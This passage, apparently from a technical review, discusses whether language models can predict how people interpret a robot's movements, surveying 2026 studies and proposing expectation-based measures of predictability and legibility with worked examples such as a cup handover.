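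Other evidence is more mixed. The October 2026 overview *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that leading models match people on many tests of reasoning about beliefs, but that simple changes to the format can still cause errors. It adds that a model that correctly describes what someone believes doesn't always act accordingly. If a robot used the same model to judge its plans and choose its actions, the model would need to both describe beliefs correctly and act on them.

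Researchers have also begun to study how the models do it. The overview describes work by Zhu and colleagues, who could separately read out a character's belief and the true state of the world from the internal activity of two small models. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) found parts of a model that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world, and other parts that retrieve the answer. They conclude that general-purpose mechanisms account for much of this ability, but leave open whether the models also have mechanisms specific to beliefs. An observer model for the Fetch has to keep the person's belief separate from the true state of the world, since the person doesn't know that the robot could tip over.

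Language models can also infer a goal from the first few actions, as a human observer does. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) gives examples with lettered blocks. After a single uninformative action, a model may rate all the goals as equally likely. After block A goes onto S and C onto A, it picks the goal that includes that stack. A Bayesian observer would respond similarly. But a good stand-in for a human observer has to reproduce people's mistakes as well as their correct inferences. A model that recognises the robot's goal sooner than people do would cause the planner to overestimate how clear the robot's movements are to them.

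Judging movement may be harder than judging a written plan, because a legible reach can differ from an ordinary one by a few centimetres in the first half-second. In *OSCAR* (2026), a model that watched 32 frames from each robot video agreed with people about whether the robot had succeeded in 78 of 100 cases. Half of the 100 cases were successes. *RoboWorM* (2026) found that current models have significant difficulty with fine details of space and time in robot videos.

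Language models also have trouble predicting surprise. *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (2026) had five of them fill in questionnaires about human-robot encounters and compared their answers with people's ratings. The models did well on engagement but failed on strangeness. If this carries over to movement, it is a serious problem, because a planner needs to predict when an exaggerated path will start to look strange. The paper also notes that in earlier studies, language models used in place of human participants were biased towards positive answers and had difficulty predicting individuals.

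None of these 2026 studies shows a current model the beginning of a robot's movement and compares its guess with people's. A good first test would use the published movements from the comparison of ten formulas, because people's success rates on them are already known. If a model did well, it could label the 10,000 examples that SLOT-V needs, though SLOT-V would then also learn the model's errors.

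*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) calls it an open question whether the large general-purpose models that now control many robots can themselves produce legible motion, since developers train most of them to complete tasks and not to be understood. The paper suggests that legible motion might emerge from the right training, or that designers could steer a model towards it while the robot is running.

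### Measures that leave people's expectations open

*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, published in October 2026, keeps the established definitions of predictability and legibility but no longer assumes a cost function. In its place is p_H, a model of people's expectations that researchers can estimate however they like:

predictability = (1 ÷ N) × log p_H(whole path | goal, situation)

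legibility = weighted average over time of p_H(true goal | movement so far, situation)

N is the number of steps in the path, and the weights in the second formula favour early moments, as before. Dividing by N lets researchers compare paths of different lengths, but it can hide a sudden lurch. If each of 100 steps has a log-probability of −1, the score is −1. If one of them drops to −20, the score falls only to −1.19, even though the lurch may have made a person beside the robot jump out of the way. The paper therefore recommends reporting rare and extreme behaviour separately.

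To estimate p_H, the paper proposes collecting demonstrations of how people would choose to see the task done and fitting a probability distribution to them. The distribution could represent all five ways people expected HERB to reach for the bottle, which no single cost function could. But when people's expectations are spread over many paths, even the best path will score low on predictability.

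Demonstrations may not suit a robot's body, so the paper also uses people's interventions:

p_H(path) ∝ p(path | demonstrations) × P(nobody intervenes | path)

Suppose half of the people who demonstrate handing over a cup do it quickly, 40% do it slowly and 10% put the cup down on the table first. When the robot tries these, people stop half of its quick handovers and 10% of the others. Multiplying the share of people who demonstrate each handover by the share of the robot's attempts that people don't stop gives 0.25, 0.36 and 0.09, which rescale to 36%, 51% and 13%. The slow handover is now the most expected, even though most people wouldn't choose it themselves.

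This treats a lack of intervention as a sign that people expected the movement, but they may have missed a mistake, as some people did when supervising the robot arm. The paper calls both estimates proxies and recommends checking them against how well other people anticipate the robot, how surprised they are and how often they step in. For legibility, it recommends reporting which goals were included and how long people took to infer the right one. Otherwise, a high score may just mean that the list of goals was short.
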